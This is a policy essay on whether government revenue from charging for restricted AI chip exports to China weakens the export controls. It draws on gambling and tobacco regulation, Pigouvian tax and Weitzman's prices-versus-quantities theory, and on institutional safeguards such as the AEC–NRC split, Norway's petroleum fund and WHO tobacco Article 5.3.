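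Neither theory explains much about how an honest official comes to give in to revenue pressure. Peter Adams, a New Zealand addiction researcher and former clinical psychologist, tries to explain this in *Minimising the impact of gambling in the subtle degradation of democratic systems* (2004). He imagines a policy analyst called Karen whose agency both regulates gambling and runs the national lotteries. Lottery profits are falling. Karen is reviewing the law on gambling advertisements and has come to favour a compulsory code, but her own agency runs the most aggressive advertisements. Recommending the code would annoy her superiors at once. Hardly anyone would notice if she softened her advice, and she could tell herself that a weak recommendation is at least a step in the right direction.

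Adams invented Karen, drawing on conversations over ten years in the field, and in his account nobody bribes her or gives her an order. He offers her case as a plausible risk, not as evidence that such things happen. He also describes each such concession as largely untraceable. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because investigators would find little even if the theory were correct.

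Adams, in *Moral Jeopardy*, goes further and treats taking the profits of an addictive product as a harmful habit in its own right. By his figures, problem gamblers make up about 2.3 percent of most populations but account for 40 to 50 percent of spending on gambling. Governments that take a fixed share of that spending would find the habit hard to stop, because ending only the harmful gambling would remove nearly half their gambling revenue, even if everyone else kept playing. That revenue comes from the people they have most reason to protect. This part of the argument does not automatically apply to chips, because chip buyers are not addicts and there is no comparable evidence that the most dangerous customers spend the most.

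The idea of dependence transfers more easily. Adams describes dependence, in a state as in a person, as reliance on one relationship that crowds out others. In the model, dependence raises the weight on revenue over time. Suppose a charge brings in an unexpected sum in the first year. The budget was complete without it, so officials give the money a weight of only 0.1 and permit 51 units. The legislature then spends the money on clinics. A limit that cuts revenue would now close a clinic, so the weight rises to 0.5 and officials permit 55 units. The additional revenue pays for more clinics, and at a weight of 1 they permit 60. Officials have loosened the limit even though the product is no safer and they are no less honest. Adams's 2007 checklist for organisations offered money of this kind covers dependence under "extent", the degree to which the recipient relies on the money, according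 to a summary from the University of Hong Kong.

A government can come to depend on revenue before it receives any. In January 1998 President Clinton proposed $65.5 billion of child care and education programmes, to be funded by a tobacco deal that Congress had not yet passed. Yandle and colleagues say he was willing to compromise with the industry to get the money, but the bill failed that June.

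### How the restriction would erode

In the model, a restriction is a single number, which officials can raise. If they wanted more revenue from chips, they could relax the January 2026 rule's cap on shipments to China or license a faster chip. Jeannette Chu, a former policy adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), asked after the H20 announcement how the administration would ensure that reviewers still judged licences "on the basis of facts and merit".

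A restriction can also weaken while the rule stays the same, because an agency can inspect less often or accept a doubtful answer about who will use the product. But a fiscal stake does not reduce every kind of enforcement. A treasury loses money when smugglers avoid its charge, so it has a good reason to pursue them. Any leniency is therefore more likely to benefit sellers who have paid.

If one company supplies most of the revenue, its bankruptcy or a loss of customers to an untaxed rival becomes a budget problem, so officials may shield it from lawsuits or competitors. Yandle and colleagues accuse American states of doing this for cigarette makers.

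A government that sells the product itself can easily go further and promote it. In Adams's example, the lottery managers respond to falling profits with television advertising and new games. For chips, promotion would mean American diplomats pressing China to allow more chip imports. A government might do that for ordinary trade reasons, but it would be odd to promote a product it restricts as dangerous.

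The last kind of damage is to cooperation with allies. Export controls work poorly if a buyer can get the same technology from another country, so the United States has asked allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit their own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Those countries give up exports and tax revenue because the United States says the sales are dangerous. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump’s unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks*, companies previously could not pay to get around American controls, however much the lost sales were worth. Evan Feigenbaum, an official in the Bush administration, told Quartz that waiving the controls for payment signals that national security is "negotiable and up for bidding".

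An ally might object to any loosening of a control, but payment also makes the reason for it unclear. When the United States relaxes a control without charging, an allied government can infer that American officials now think the product less dangerous, and may relax its own rule to match. When the United States charges, the ally cannot tell whether officials changed their assessment or accepted the risk for the money. The ally will also find it harder to explain to its own companies why they should forgo the kind of sales from which the American treasury is earning money. It could drop its restriction, or copy the American scheme and charge for exceptions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encouraged the idea that the scheme would spread when he asked on television, "Why not expand it?" (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

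Revenue is not the only cause of this loss of trust. In a July 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Krishnamoorthi and Meeks warned that the administration had put the credibility of the controls at risk by using them in trade talks with China. Bessent had called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" weeks before the 15 percent share was announced. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that the deal was "ruinous for a functioning export control regime", but she blamed political whim. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thought that the outcry from Congress, the press and the bureaucracy would discourage the government from weakening the controls further.

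### Whether a small sum can matter

By early November 2026 the chip tariff had raised only about 0.02 percent of federal tax revenue. It is hard to believe a president would risk the country's security for so little money, or that Congress would notice if the money disappeared. In the model, this objection is that the weight *w* is close to zero. When *w* is 0.1, the government permits one unit too many, and the loss is trivial.

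Critics can reply that the condition does not depend on the size of the federal budget. Officials decide how much weight to give the money, and they may value it for reasons unrelated to balancing the budget, such as political credit. Yandle and colleagues argue that an earlier national tobacco deal, negotiated in 1997, failed in Congress partly because the state attorneys general would have taken most of the credit, leaving little for Congress or the president. A president who announces that a company will pay the public 25 percent of its sales can claim a victory, even if the sum is a tiny share of the budget. He may not even need to collect the money. In the case of the H20, Nvidia never paid it.

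This is a good reply, but it proves less than the critics want. Credit for an announcement comes all at once, like the proceeds of an auction, so it gives a president a reason to open the trade on terms he can advertise, but much less reason to approve each further shipment. To explain a steady loosening, the critics would have to show that the president also wants to boast about a growing total.

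The other reply concerns the interests of a single agency. Suppose that $50 million of an agency's $200 million budget comes from charges it keeps. Losing that money would barely affect the federal budget, but the agency would lose a quarter of its income. Peter Harrell, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, made a similar point when he said that the H20 deal gave agencies "perverse budgetary incentives" to issue licences.

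The argument is weak when applied to BIS, which has no claim on the tariff revenue. Adams suggests that regulators can also gain "leverage and kudos" when the industry they oversee grows, which might apply to BIS even if it receives no money. But Yandle and colleagues observe that agencies tend to pursue their own missions single-mindedly, which should lead BIS to favour security over revenue. Export Compliance Daily reports that the August 2025 announcement surprised BIS officials and that some of the agency's career staff learned of the arrangement from the news. If the prospect of money influenced that decision, it influenced people above them.

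## The case for charging for a restricted product

Economists have argued for about a century that governments should charge for products that do harm. Buyers and sellers don't have to consider the harm their trade does to other people, so they trade too much. In the 1920s the English economist Arthur Pigou argued for a tax to correct this. A *Pigouvian tax* is a charge on each unit of a product equal to the harm that one more unit does to people outside the sale. Buyers then give up the units that are worth less to them than the price including the tax, and the treasury collects the tax on the rest.

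### A tax equal to the harm

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $6 to make and sell, and does $3 of harm to people other than the smoker, through smoke in the home and public spending on health care. (The numbers are invented.) At $6, smokers buy 100 million packs a year, and each $1 increase in price cuts sales by 5 million packs. A $3 tax raises the price to $9 and reduces sales to 85 million. Smokers valued the 15 million packs they gave up at between $6 and $9, so they lose $1.50 a pack on average, while other people avoid $3 of harm. The country is $22.5 million better off. The treasury also collects $255 million, enough to pay for the harm done by the remaining packs.

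| Tax per pack | Packs sold (millions) | Revenue ($ millions) | Harm to others ($ millions) | Net gain compared with no tax ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| $3 | 85 | 255 | 255 | 22.5 |
| $6 | 70 | 420 | 210 | 0 |
| $10 | 50 | 500 | 150 | −100 |

A government that cared only about money would charge $10, and smokers would buy far fewer packs than they should. Critics of the chip charge fear the opposite, that revenue leads officials to permit too many sales. The risks differ because under a tax, officials set only the rate and smokers decide how much to buy. No official approves individual packs, so none can approve too many to raise money. Officials might still resist an advertising ban, which would cut sales without raising any revenue.

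Cigarette taxes reduce smoking, but Pigou's argument about harm to others only partly justifies them, because most of the harm from smoking falls on the smoker. Supporters of high taxes add that many smokers started young and wish they could stop.

### What the administration and Nvidia argued

The administration did not defend the chip charge as a tax on harm. In August 2025 an interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about critics who said that the United States was putting a price on national security. "There are no national security concerns here," he answered, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025). He placed the H20 "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". If he was right, the chip did no harm for a tax to correct, so a Pigouvian tax on it would be zero and the charge needs some other justification.

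Bessent's main argument was about influence. He said that the deal could make Nvidia's chips "the bellwether for Chinese technology" while giving the taxpayer a share. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025) reports that he also said the United States did not want Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, to have a "digital belt and road", a reference to China's programme of building roads, ports and power stations abroad.

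Nvidia has made a similar case for years. Huang wants "the American tech stack" to become the global standard, according to *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025). He noted that many of the best open-source AI models come from China. Developers tune their software to the chips they have, so a model built on Nvidia's chips gives users in other countries a reason to buy those chips. Shortly before he spoke, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had released a model with a feature that made it perform better on Chinese-made chips. In December 2026, Huang told lawmakers that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, and that America must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (ABC News, 2026). He accepted that national security requires some limits on sales.

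Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. A more serious problem is that the Chinese government can prevent the dependence that the sales are meant to create. In August 2025 it was already urging companies to avoid the H20. Bessent took this as a sign that Beijing feared Nvidia's chips would become the standard in China. If he was right, Beijing was already acting to prevent that. Dependence also gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply, and a financial stake in the sales gives it a reason, though so far a small one, not to.

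Sales in China could also help pay for American research. But even in their best quarter, licensed sales to China were only about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so losing them would hardly have limited its research. Gordon reports that in August 2025 Huang described China as a $50 billion opportunity for that year, and sales on that scale would make the argument much stronger.

These are all arguments for selling the chips, but they count against charging for them. A charge means that Nvidia must either raise its prices or accept a lower profit, and both help Huawei. In 2025 Nvidia warned investors that a revenue share could "benefit competitors that are not subject to such arrangements". A government whose only aim was to keep Chinese developers on American chips would charge nothing, and might subsidise the sales.

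### A public share of the gain

The best argument for the charge is that the public should share in the value of a permission the government grants. The president made this argument at the time. Public Radio East's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) quotes him as telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something". He had asked for 20 percent, and Capital Brief quotes him as saying "I don't want it myself" and that he wanted it for the country.

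Economists call income beyond what a seller needs to make a sale worthwhile *rent*. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had roughly 700,000 in stock. Suppose Nvidia would have accepted as little as $20,000 a chip from these buyers. A licence to sell at $27,000 would then be worth $7,000 a chip in rent to its shareholders. A 25 percent charge would take $6,750 of that and leave Nvidia $250 ahead, so it would still sell. Unlike most taxes, the charge would raise money without discouraging the activity it taxes.

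Analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post in 2025 thought Nvidia and AMD could comfortably share their revenue because the deal covered older models. Nvidia had already paid to design those chips. Companies already pay tax on profits, but there is a fair case for the government to take more when the profit comes from an exemption that competitors cannot count on.

The size of the rent is hard to determine. Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified that Huang had told the president a 25 percent fee would make the sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Nvidia later sold billions of dollars' worth of chips under a 25 percent tariff. Huang may have been bargaining, or the tariff may have cost Nvidia less than 25 percent of its sales, since customs applies it to the declared import value. Either way, officials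 who set a charge by asking the seller what it can afford should expect a low answer. Auctioning export permissions would make companies show what the permissions were worth to them.

It also matters how the government uses the money. Bessent said it would go to paying down the national debt (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a 'model'*). That would make sense for a government worried about depending on the revenue, because public services would not be cut if the revenue fell. But the proclamation that created the 25 percent tariff does not reserve the money for debt or any other purpose.

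Bessent also called the chip deal a "beta test" and said, "I think we could see it in other industries over time." The argument about rent would support such deals wherever the government already restricts a product and can safely permit some sales. It also gives a government a reason to restrict products it would otherwise have left alone, because it can charge for an exemption only if there is a restriction. The administration barred the H20 in April 2025 and that summer asked for a share of the sales. Nothing in the public record shows that it imposed the ban to raise money, but a company in another industry could reasonably worry about a ban followed by a similar request.

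### When a limit works better than a charge

A government that wants to reduce harm can set a charge and let buyers decide how much to buy, or it can limit the quantity directly. If officials knew exactly what each unit was worth and how much harm it did, either method would produce the same sales. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which is better when they don't know this.

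He considered something desirable, such as clean air. Producing a quantity *q* of it costs C(q) and brings benefits B(q). Officials either order a quantity or offer a price for each unit, and they are unsure of the costs. The advantage of the price over the quantity is approximately

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

- Δ is the expected gain from using a price instead of a quantity. When it is negative, the quantity is better.
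- σ² is the variance of officials' error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. If they make no errors, Δ is zero.
- C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how fast it rises as the quantity grows.
- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. It is negative, because each further unit of clean air is worth less than the one before.

When officials set a price, producers respond to costs that the officials failed to foresee. If marginal cost is higher than expected by an amount *a*, they produce a/C″ less. The second term in the formula is the benefit of producing less when production is expensive and more when it is cheap. The first term is negative and represents the damage from letting the quantity vary, which is large when the benefit depends on getting the quantity right. A price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a fixed quantity is better if marginal benefit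 is steeper.

The benefit of keeping a chip out of a rival's hands is the harm avoided, and the cost is the value of the lost sale. If each additional chip sold does much more harm than the one before, B″ is a large negative number and a limit works better than a charge.

The model used earlier for the critics' argument illustrates this. In that model, the next unit sold was worth 100 − q on average. Suppose officials think demand is equally likely to be strong, with the next unit worth 120 − q, or weak, with the next unit worth 80 − q. A limit of 50 units produces sales of 50 in both cases, while a charge of 50 per unit produces sales of 70 when demand is strong and 30 when it is weak.

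If every unit does harm of 50, the charge is better. Under strong demand it lets through 20 more units than the limit would, worth 1,200 and doing 1,000 of harm. Under weak demand it stops 20 units worth 800 that would have done 1,000 of harm. But if the harm from each additional unit rises steadily, from 10 at the thirtieth unit to 90 at the seventieth, the limit is better. The 20 extra units under strong demand are still worth 1,200 but do 1,400 of harm, and the 20 units stopped under weak demand are still worth 800 but would have done only 600.

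| Harm from the next unit | Gain from the charge, strong demand | Gain from the charge, weak demand | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 1,200 − 1,000 = 200 | 1,000 − 800 = 200 | 200 |
| Rising from 10 to 90 | 1,200 − 1,400 = −200 | 600 − 800 = −200 | −200 |

The formula gives the same answers, with σ² = 400, C″ = 1, and B″ equal to 0 in the first row and −2 in the second.

Weitzman's examples of steep benefits include an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. It is better to order that number than to offer airlines a price per flight, which might attract too few planes, a disaster, or more than anyone could use. He also mentions defence, where a country needs enough to neutralise an opponent's attack and gains little from falling just short.

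He thought the two mistakes were unequal. A price can go badly wrong if benefits turn out to be very steep or producers respond much more than expected, but it rarely beats a quantity limit by a comparable amount. Officials who are unsure of both slopes therefore have some reason to prefer a limit.

When many companies make a product, a single price also leads the lowest-cost producers to supply more and the highest-cost producers to supply less. This advantage hardly applies to chips, because two American companies design nearly all of those covered by the tariff. A price does sort Chinese buyers by how much they will pay, but that doesn't show which of them are safest, since a buyer with military uses in mind might well offer the most.

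### How steeply the harm rises

One answer is that computing power for a rival resembles Weitzman's defence example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted these chips partly because it feared that China would use them to develop AI that surpassed American military capabilities. If that requires some minimum amount of computing power, the chips that take China past the minimum do far more harm than earlier chips. A charge would be a poor way to keep China below that minimum, since China could exceed it by paying.

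Chinese companies will want chips most when AI is most useful, which may also be when AI is most dangerous. Weitzman showed that when demand and danger rise together, this favours limits on sales over charges, because a charge allows the most sales when the danger is greatest.

The other answer is that harm rises slowly or hardly at all. China already has a good deal of computing power, and AI models generally gain less from each addition. China may also have other sources of chips. Weitzman noted that if an organisation can buy any amount of a product from outside at a fixed price, the marginal benefit of producing it is flat. Similarly, if a Chinese company could replace every missing H200 with a Huawei chip at a steady price, it would lose only the difference in price and quality when an H200 was withheld. The harm from selling one more H200 would then be small and roughly constant, and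 a charge would be a reasonable way to deal with it.

The orders for 2 million H200s suggest that Chinese companies lacked such substitutes in late 2025. They may have them later, and the flat case will become more convincing as Chinese chips improve. Other countries' policies needn't change how a government chooses. Weitzman (2019) found that the same comparison of slopes applies when several governments regulate pollution and respond to one another, provided their uncertainties are independent.

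The administration's policy implies that quantity matters. It caps shipments to China at half the American volume and still denies nearly all licenses for faster chips. Neither rule would make much sense if officials believed that each additional chip did the same small harm. But the cap is only a loose version of Weitzman's limit, because it rises when Americans buy more H200s.

In Weitzman's formula, uncertainty about the overall level of harm from the chips affects a charge and a limit equally, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The choice depends on the slope, meaning how quickly the harm from each additional chip rises as more are sold. The public arguments over the H20 and the H200 were nearly all about the level.

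### What 25 percent leaves undone

A 25 percent charge on a $27,000 chip is $6,750. As a Pigouvian tax, that would be the right amount only if one more H200 in China caused $6,750 of expected harm. The rate came out of talks between the president and Huang, and neither Huang nor Teter described any estimate of that harm.

The expected harm from each chip would be very hard to estimate. Suppose a million chips raised the chance of a war costing $10 trillion by one in a thousand. The expected harm would be $10 billion, or $10,000 a chip, which is 37 percent of the price. If the increase were one in ten thousand, the right charge would be $1,000, or less than 4 percent. Nobody can measure such probabilities closely enough to choose between these rates. The 25 percent charge is also based on the chip's declared value, so a discount reduces the charge without making the chip less dangerous.

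A cigarette tax reduces harm by reducing the number of packs people smoke, though each pack is as harmful as before. The chip charge could likewise reduce harm only by reducing sales, but the administration wants those sales to keep China using American technology. If Nvidia pays the whole charge out of its economic rent, as in the best defence of the charge, sales do not fall at all.

Defenders can reply that the licence conditions, not the charge, are meant to deal with the harm. The January 2026 rule forbids military use, in addition to imposing the cap and the laboratory tests. Nvidia said that selling to customers "vetted by the Department of Commerce" struck "a thoughtful balance". This position is coherent, because a government can use one rule to keep sales safe and a separate charge to share the profit from them.

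The case for charging then depends on whether the conditions can be enforced. American officials can check the cap and the laboratory tests before a chip leaves the country. The ban on military use applies once the chip is in China, where checking is much harder. AsiaOne reports that Teter knew of no visits by Nvidia to confirm that authorised customers were using the H200s. Asked whether the company had verified all the shipments, he said, "I don't think we have." Nvidia's new tracking system is poorly suited to chips of that generation, and the company often cannot see who rents computing power from the cloud providers it supplies. His testimony concerned Nvidia's checks, so it does not rule out inspections by the US government.

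Teter also helped to negotiate the licence conditions, at the request of the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. He sent draft terms to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, four of China's largest technology companies, and passed their proposed changes on to American officials. Gooding reports that the chairmen of the two House committees that questioned him objected to Nvidia's "helping Chinese companies like Alibaba negotiate the security conditions". It is sensible to ask customers whether they can comply with a condition. But a customer that did not intend to comply would also ask for looser terms, and Nvidia earned money only if the sales went ahead.

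## The case that the design of institutions decides

Supporters of the third view accept that governments will always earn money from some of the things they restrict. Every tax on tobacco, alcohol or petrol gives a government a financial stake in sales, and no government is likely to give up all of these taxes. They argue that what matters is whether the people who set the restriction can gain from the money.

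In the earlier model of a government choosing how many units to permit, revenue distorts the choice only through *w*, the weight officials give to revenue. Supporters of the third view think laws and the organisation of government can change this weight, which critics of the chip charge tend to treat as a fixed trait of officials.

### How each safeguard works

Revenue influences a decision through several steps, and each safeguard interrupts a different one. A sale brings in money, the money goes into a budget, and somebody comes to rely on that budget. That person then makes the decision or pressures whoever does.

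| Safeguard | Link it cuts | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Between the money and the regulator's own budget and standing | Pressure from the president or legislature above both bodies |
| Revenue-blind rule | Between expected revenue and the reasons a regulator may act on | Revenue as an unspoken reason |
| Outside veto | Between one body's wish for revenue and the final decision | Pressure on the outside body |
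| Saving the revenue | Between this year's sales and this year's spending | The wish for larger savings |
| Earmark | Between the money and the general budget | Pressure from the cause that receives it |
| Replacing lost revenue in advance | Between a tighter restriction and a budget shortfall | Opposition from whoever pays the replacement |
| Expiry date | Between past revenue and plans for future budgets | Pressure to renew |
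| Published accounts | Between a concession and the secrecy that protects it | Concessions that voters see and accept |

Separation gives regulation and revenue collection to different officials, as when the United States broke up its offshore oil agency after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. A revenue-blind rule leaves the same officials in charge but forbids them to base decisions on the money they would raise, as Congress did for the agency that auctions radio spectrum. Officials can still consider the money and write down a different reason. But the rule gives an honest official an answer to a worried budget director, and courts can enforce it.

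A veto adds a second decision-maker. If officials who value the revenue would permit 55 units and an outside body with no stake in it would permit 50, the country permits 50. But if the outside body is too cautious to permit more than 30, the country permits 30 and loses sales that do more good than harm.

Saving the revenue makes it less useful to the officials who raise it. In the model, officials permitted 55 units instead of 50 when the charge was 20 and the weight was 0.5. Suppose they must put the revenue in a fund and can spend only 3 percent of it each year. If they care only about this year's budget, the revenue from another unit is worth 0.3 to them instead of 10, and they permit 50.15 units. If they care equally about the next ten budgets, it is worth 3, and they permit 51.5. Saving therefore works best on impatient officials, who probably need the restraint most.

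Earmarking the revenue is a weaker safeguard and can make matters worse. It protects the decision only if whoever receives the money has no say over the restriction. An earmark for the regulator's own budget would give the regulator a direct interest in sales. Even an earmark for schools can free up money in the general budget, because money is fungible.

A legislature can instead replace the revenue before it tightens the restriction. A measure that cut sales by 3 million packs a year would cost North Dakota $1.32 million annually at its tax of 44 cents a pack. If the legislature raised that sum from another tax in the same bill, the budget director would have no shortfall to warn about.

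An expiry date ends a charge, or the permission it pays for, unless the government renews it. This gives officials a reason not to build permanent programmes on the money, although the beneficiaries of any such programmes will lobby for renewal. Published accounts let outsiders check whether the rules loosened as the revenue grew, but they don't remove anyone's interest in it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

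The best-known American example of separation arose from conflicting duties rather than revenue. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, had no fiscal stake in nuclear power stations. It subsidised research on them and offered to waive seven years of charges for the fuel it lent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010), historians at the agency that later took over the regulation, conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these duties and the AEC's weapons work "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency.

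In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that engineers had little experience with, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan. It offered a copy to the congressional committee that oversaw its work, but only if the committee kept it confidential.

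The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that June that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. On 2 August the commissioners approved it three to one. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Harold Vance, who voted for it. He explained that waiting for assurance of safety might delay "a very important program". The company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the reactor, but by then it would have built the plant, and the AEC would have found it much harder to refuse permission.

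Congress immediately considered separating regulation from promotion, but committee staff advised against it because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit good people. In 1957 Congress chose publicity instead. It established the advisory committee in law and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided government insurance for reactor owners.

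The conflict persisted despite publicity. In the late 1960s critics pressed the AEC to stop power stations from discharging hot water that could kill fish. The AEC answered that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed to let it regulate hot water too, it opposed the bills unless plants burning coal and oil had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would lose business to them. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of its duty to consider the environment "makes a mockery of the Act". Walker and Wellock report that the AEC had worried most about licensing delays.

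However, the AEC sometimes acted against the industry's wishes. In 1971 it proposed to cut the radioactive releases it allowed from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100, despite industry protests. Its staff also imposed safety requirements that companies opposed. Even so, one critic compared its double role to letting "the fox guard the henhouse", and the agency had lost the public's trust.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) documented how small the AEC's regulatory side had remained. In 1969 the AEC spent $9 million on regulating nuclear power, under 4 percent of its combined budget for regulation and civilian reactor development. By 1974 the share had risen to 14 percent, but the committee still called the regulators "weak and undernourished". They had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff. Their one laboratory was worth $1.7 million,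 while the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in total. The development side also managed the reactor safety research that the regulators relied on.

The committee thought the administration's original bill would change too little, because it left the regulatory division intact under a renamed commission. The committee added a research office for the regulators and required the Senate to confirm every commissioner, including those who moved over from the AEC. Companies would have to report defects promptly, and the new commission would have to tell the public and Congress about abnormal events at nuclear plants. The administration expected the operating budget for regulation to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in a year, though part of that was for safety research, which had been outside the AEC's regulatory division.

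President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate development agency opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025) in *Atomic Fission*. Industry had its own reasons to support the change. President Nixon had proposed the split during an energy crisis, partly to speed up licensing. According to the NRC's account of its origins, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies.

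Walker and Wellock judge that developmental priorities were less able to override the new agency's safety decisions. In March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted in an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the Kemeny Commission, which the president appointed to investigate, was much less impressed with the agency. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given safety primary consideration. One NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

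That finding counts against the view that separation is enough. Nearly all the NRC's staff and functions had come from the AEC's regulatory division, and the staff seem to have kept its habits. After the accident the NRC stopped granting operating licences until February 1980, tightened operator training and put at least two inspectors at each plant. Separation may have made it easier to impose these measures on the industry, but an accident on that scale would have put heavy pressure on the AEC too.

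### Norway's petroleum money

Norway has a very large fiscal stake in petroleum. Its government expected a net cash flow of 664 billion kroner (about $66 billion) from petroleum in 2025, according to Oil & Gas 360 (2025). The government pays this income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests it in shares, property and bonds around the world. A fiscal rule limits average spending from the fund, over good and bad years, to the fund's expected real return. The government estimated this return at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent from the 2018 budget (Norwegian government, *Fiscal policy in 2026*).

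Events in 2026 suggest how well this works. In *The National Budget 2026*, the government planned to spend 579 billion kroner from the fund, or 2.8 percent of its value. It later raised its forecast of the year's oil price from $67 to $91 a barrel, which increased expected oil and gas revenue by 30 percent, according to OE Digital's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26*. Yet *The Revised National Budget* reduced planned spending slightly, to 2.7 percent of the fund. A government that spent its petroleum income as it arrived would have had extra money to spend.

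The protection also works when revenue falls. The budget figures imply a fund of about 20.7 trillion kroner. If petroleum income dropped by a tenth, or 66 billion kroner, the fund would receive that much less, but the government's yearly spending limit under the 3 percent rule would fall by only 2 billion. If the fund itself lost a tenth of its value, the limit would fall by 62 billion. Norway's budget now depends far more on the world's financial markets than on this year's oil sales. A minister who wants to delay an oil field for safety reasons can do so without causing a shortfall in the next budget.

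The rule is less of a restraint on spending when the fund grows quickly. In 2024 a weak krone had helped to swell the fund, so politicians could spend more without breaking the 3 percent limit, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Norway Slows Oil Wealth Spending in Draft 2025 Budget* (2024). In 2025 the IMF called the arrangement "both prudent and exemplary" but warned about rising public spending and the growing non-oil deficits that the fund covers. Public services can come to depend on the fund's returns, but restricting oil production for a year reduces those returns only slightly.

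Saving the money still leaves the state with an interest in producing oil, because more production means a larger fund. Norway therefore also separates responsibility for safety from the management of its oil and gas. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, set up after a 1972 parliamentary decision, originally handled both, while a state oil company, Statoil, looked after the state's financial interests. At the end of 2002 the government decided to split the directorate, and its safety division became an independent agency on 1 January 2004.

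The 2004 split was a limited change, because Norway had already made different ministers responsible for resources and safety. *Our history*, published by Havtil, as the safety agency is now called, explains that the directorate already had separate divisions and answered to two ministries, one for resources and another for safety and working conditions. The reform turned the safety division into an agency under the same ministry as before. At the AEC, by contrast, the same commissioners decided on both promotion and safety. In Norway, even before the reform, an oil minister who wanted to relax a safety rule would have had to persuade the minister responsible for safety.

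Dividing responsibility can also go too far. A government can separate safety from revenue without splitting safety among many agencies. In March 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized and 123 people died. At the time, separate bodies inspected different parts of an installation, such as the lifeboats and the helicopter deck. In 1985 the government put the directorate in charge of coordinating them.

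### Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, requires governments, within their own national law, to protect their health policies on tobacco from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the member governments adopted in November 2008, cover all branches of government.

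Under the guidelines, officials should meet the tobacco industry only when necessary, and do so openly. Governments should refuse partnerships with tobacco companies and give them no special benefits. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026) adds that a government with a state-owned tobacco company must not let its investment prevent it from carrying out the convention in full. This requirement deals most directly with a fiscal stake. Without it, a finance ministry that owned a cigarette maker could oppose health warnings in meetings with the health ministry that a private company could not attend.

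Article 5.3 probably does not cover a finance minister who opposes a restriction because it would reduce tobacco excise revenue, since that revenue is an interest of the state, not the industry. The article also does not bind the United States, which signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it.

Governments differ widely in how strictly they apply the article. According to the *Handbook on implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (2025), Uganda and Botswana put it into national law, and the Philippines wrote it into civil service rules. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia rely on government guidance, which an official can usually ignore without breaking the law. The handbook also cites Thailand for treating its state-owned enterprises the same way as private ones.

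Evidence on compliance is mixed and fairly weak. Assunta (2018), in *Good country practices in the implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3*, a report for the convention's secretariat, found that many governments had adopted protective measures since 2008, but many still called industry interference the biggest obstacle to tobacco control. This does not show that the measures failed, because a government that starts recording its contacts with tobacco companies will notice more interference. A better test would compare restrictions in similar countries before and after only some of them adopted strong rules.

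### Whether a government can bind itself

Each of these safeguards depends on the government it restrains. A legislature can repeal a revenue-blind rule it passed or empty a savings fund it created. It is most likely to do so when the treasury is short of money, which is also when the safeguards matter most.

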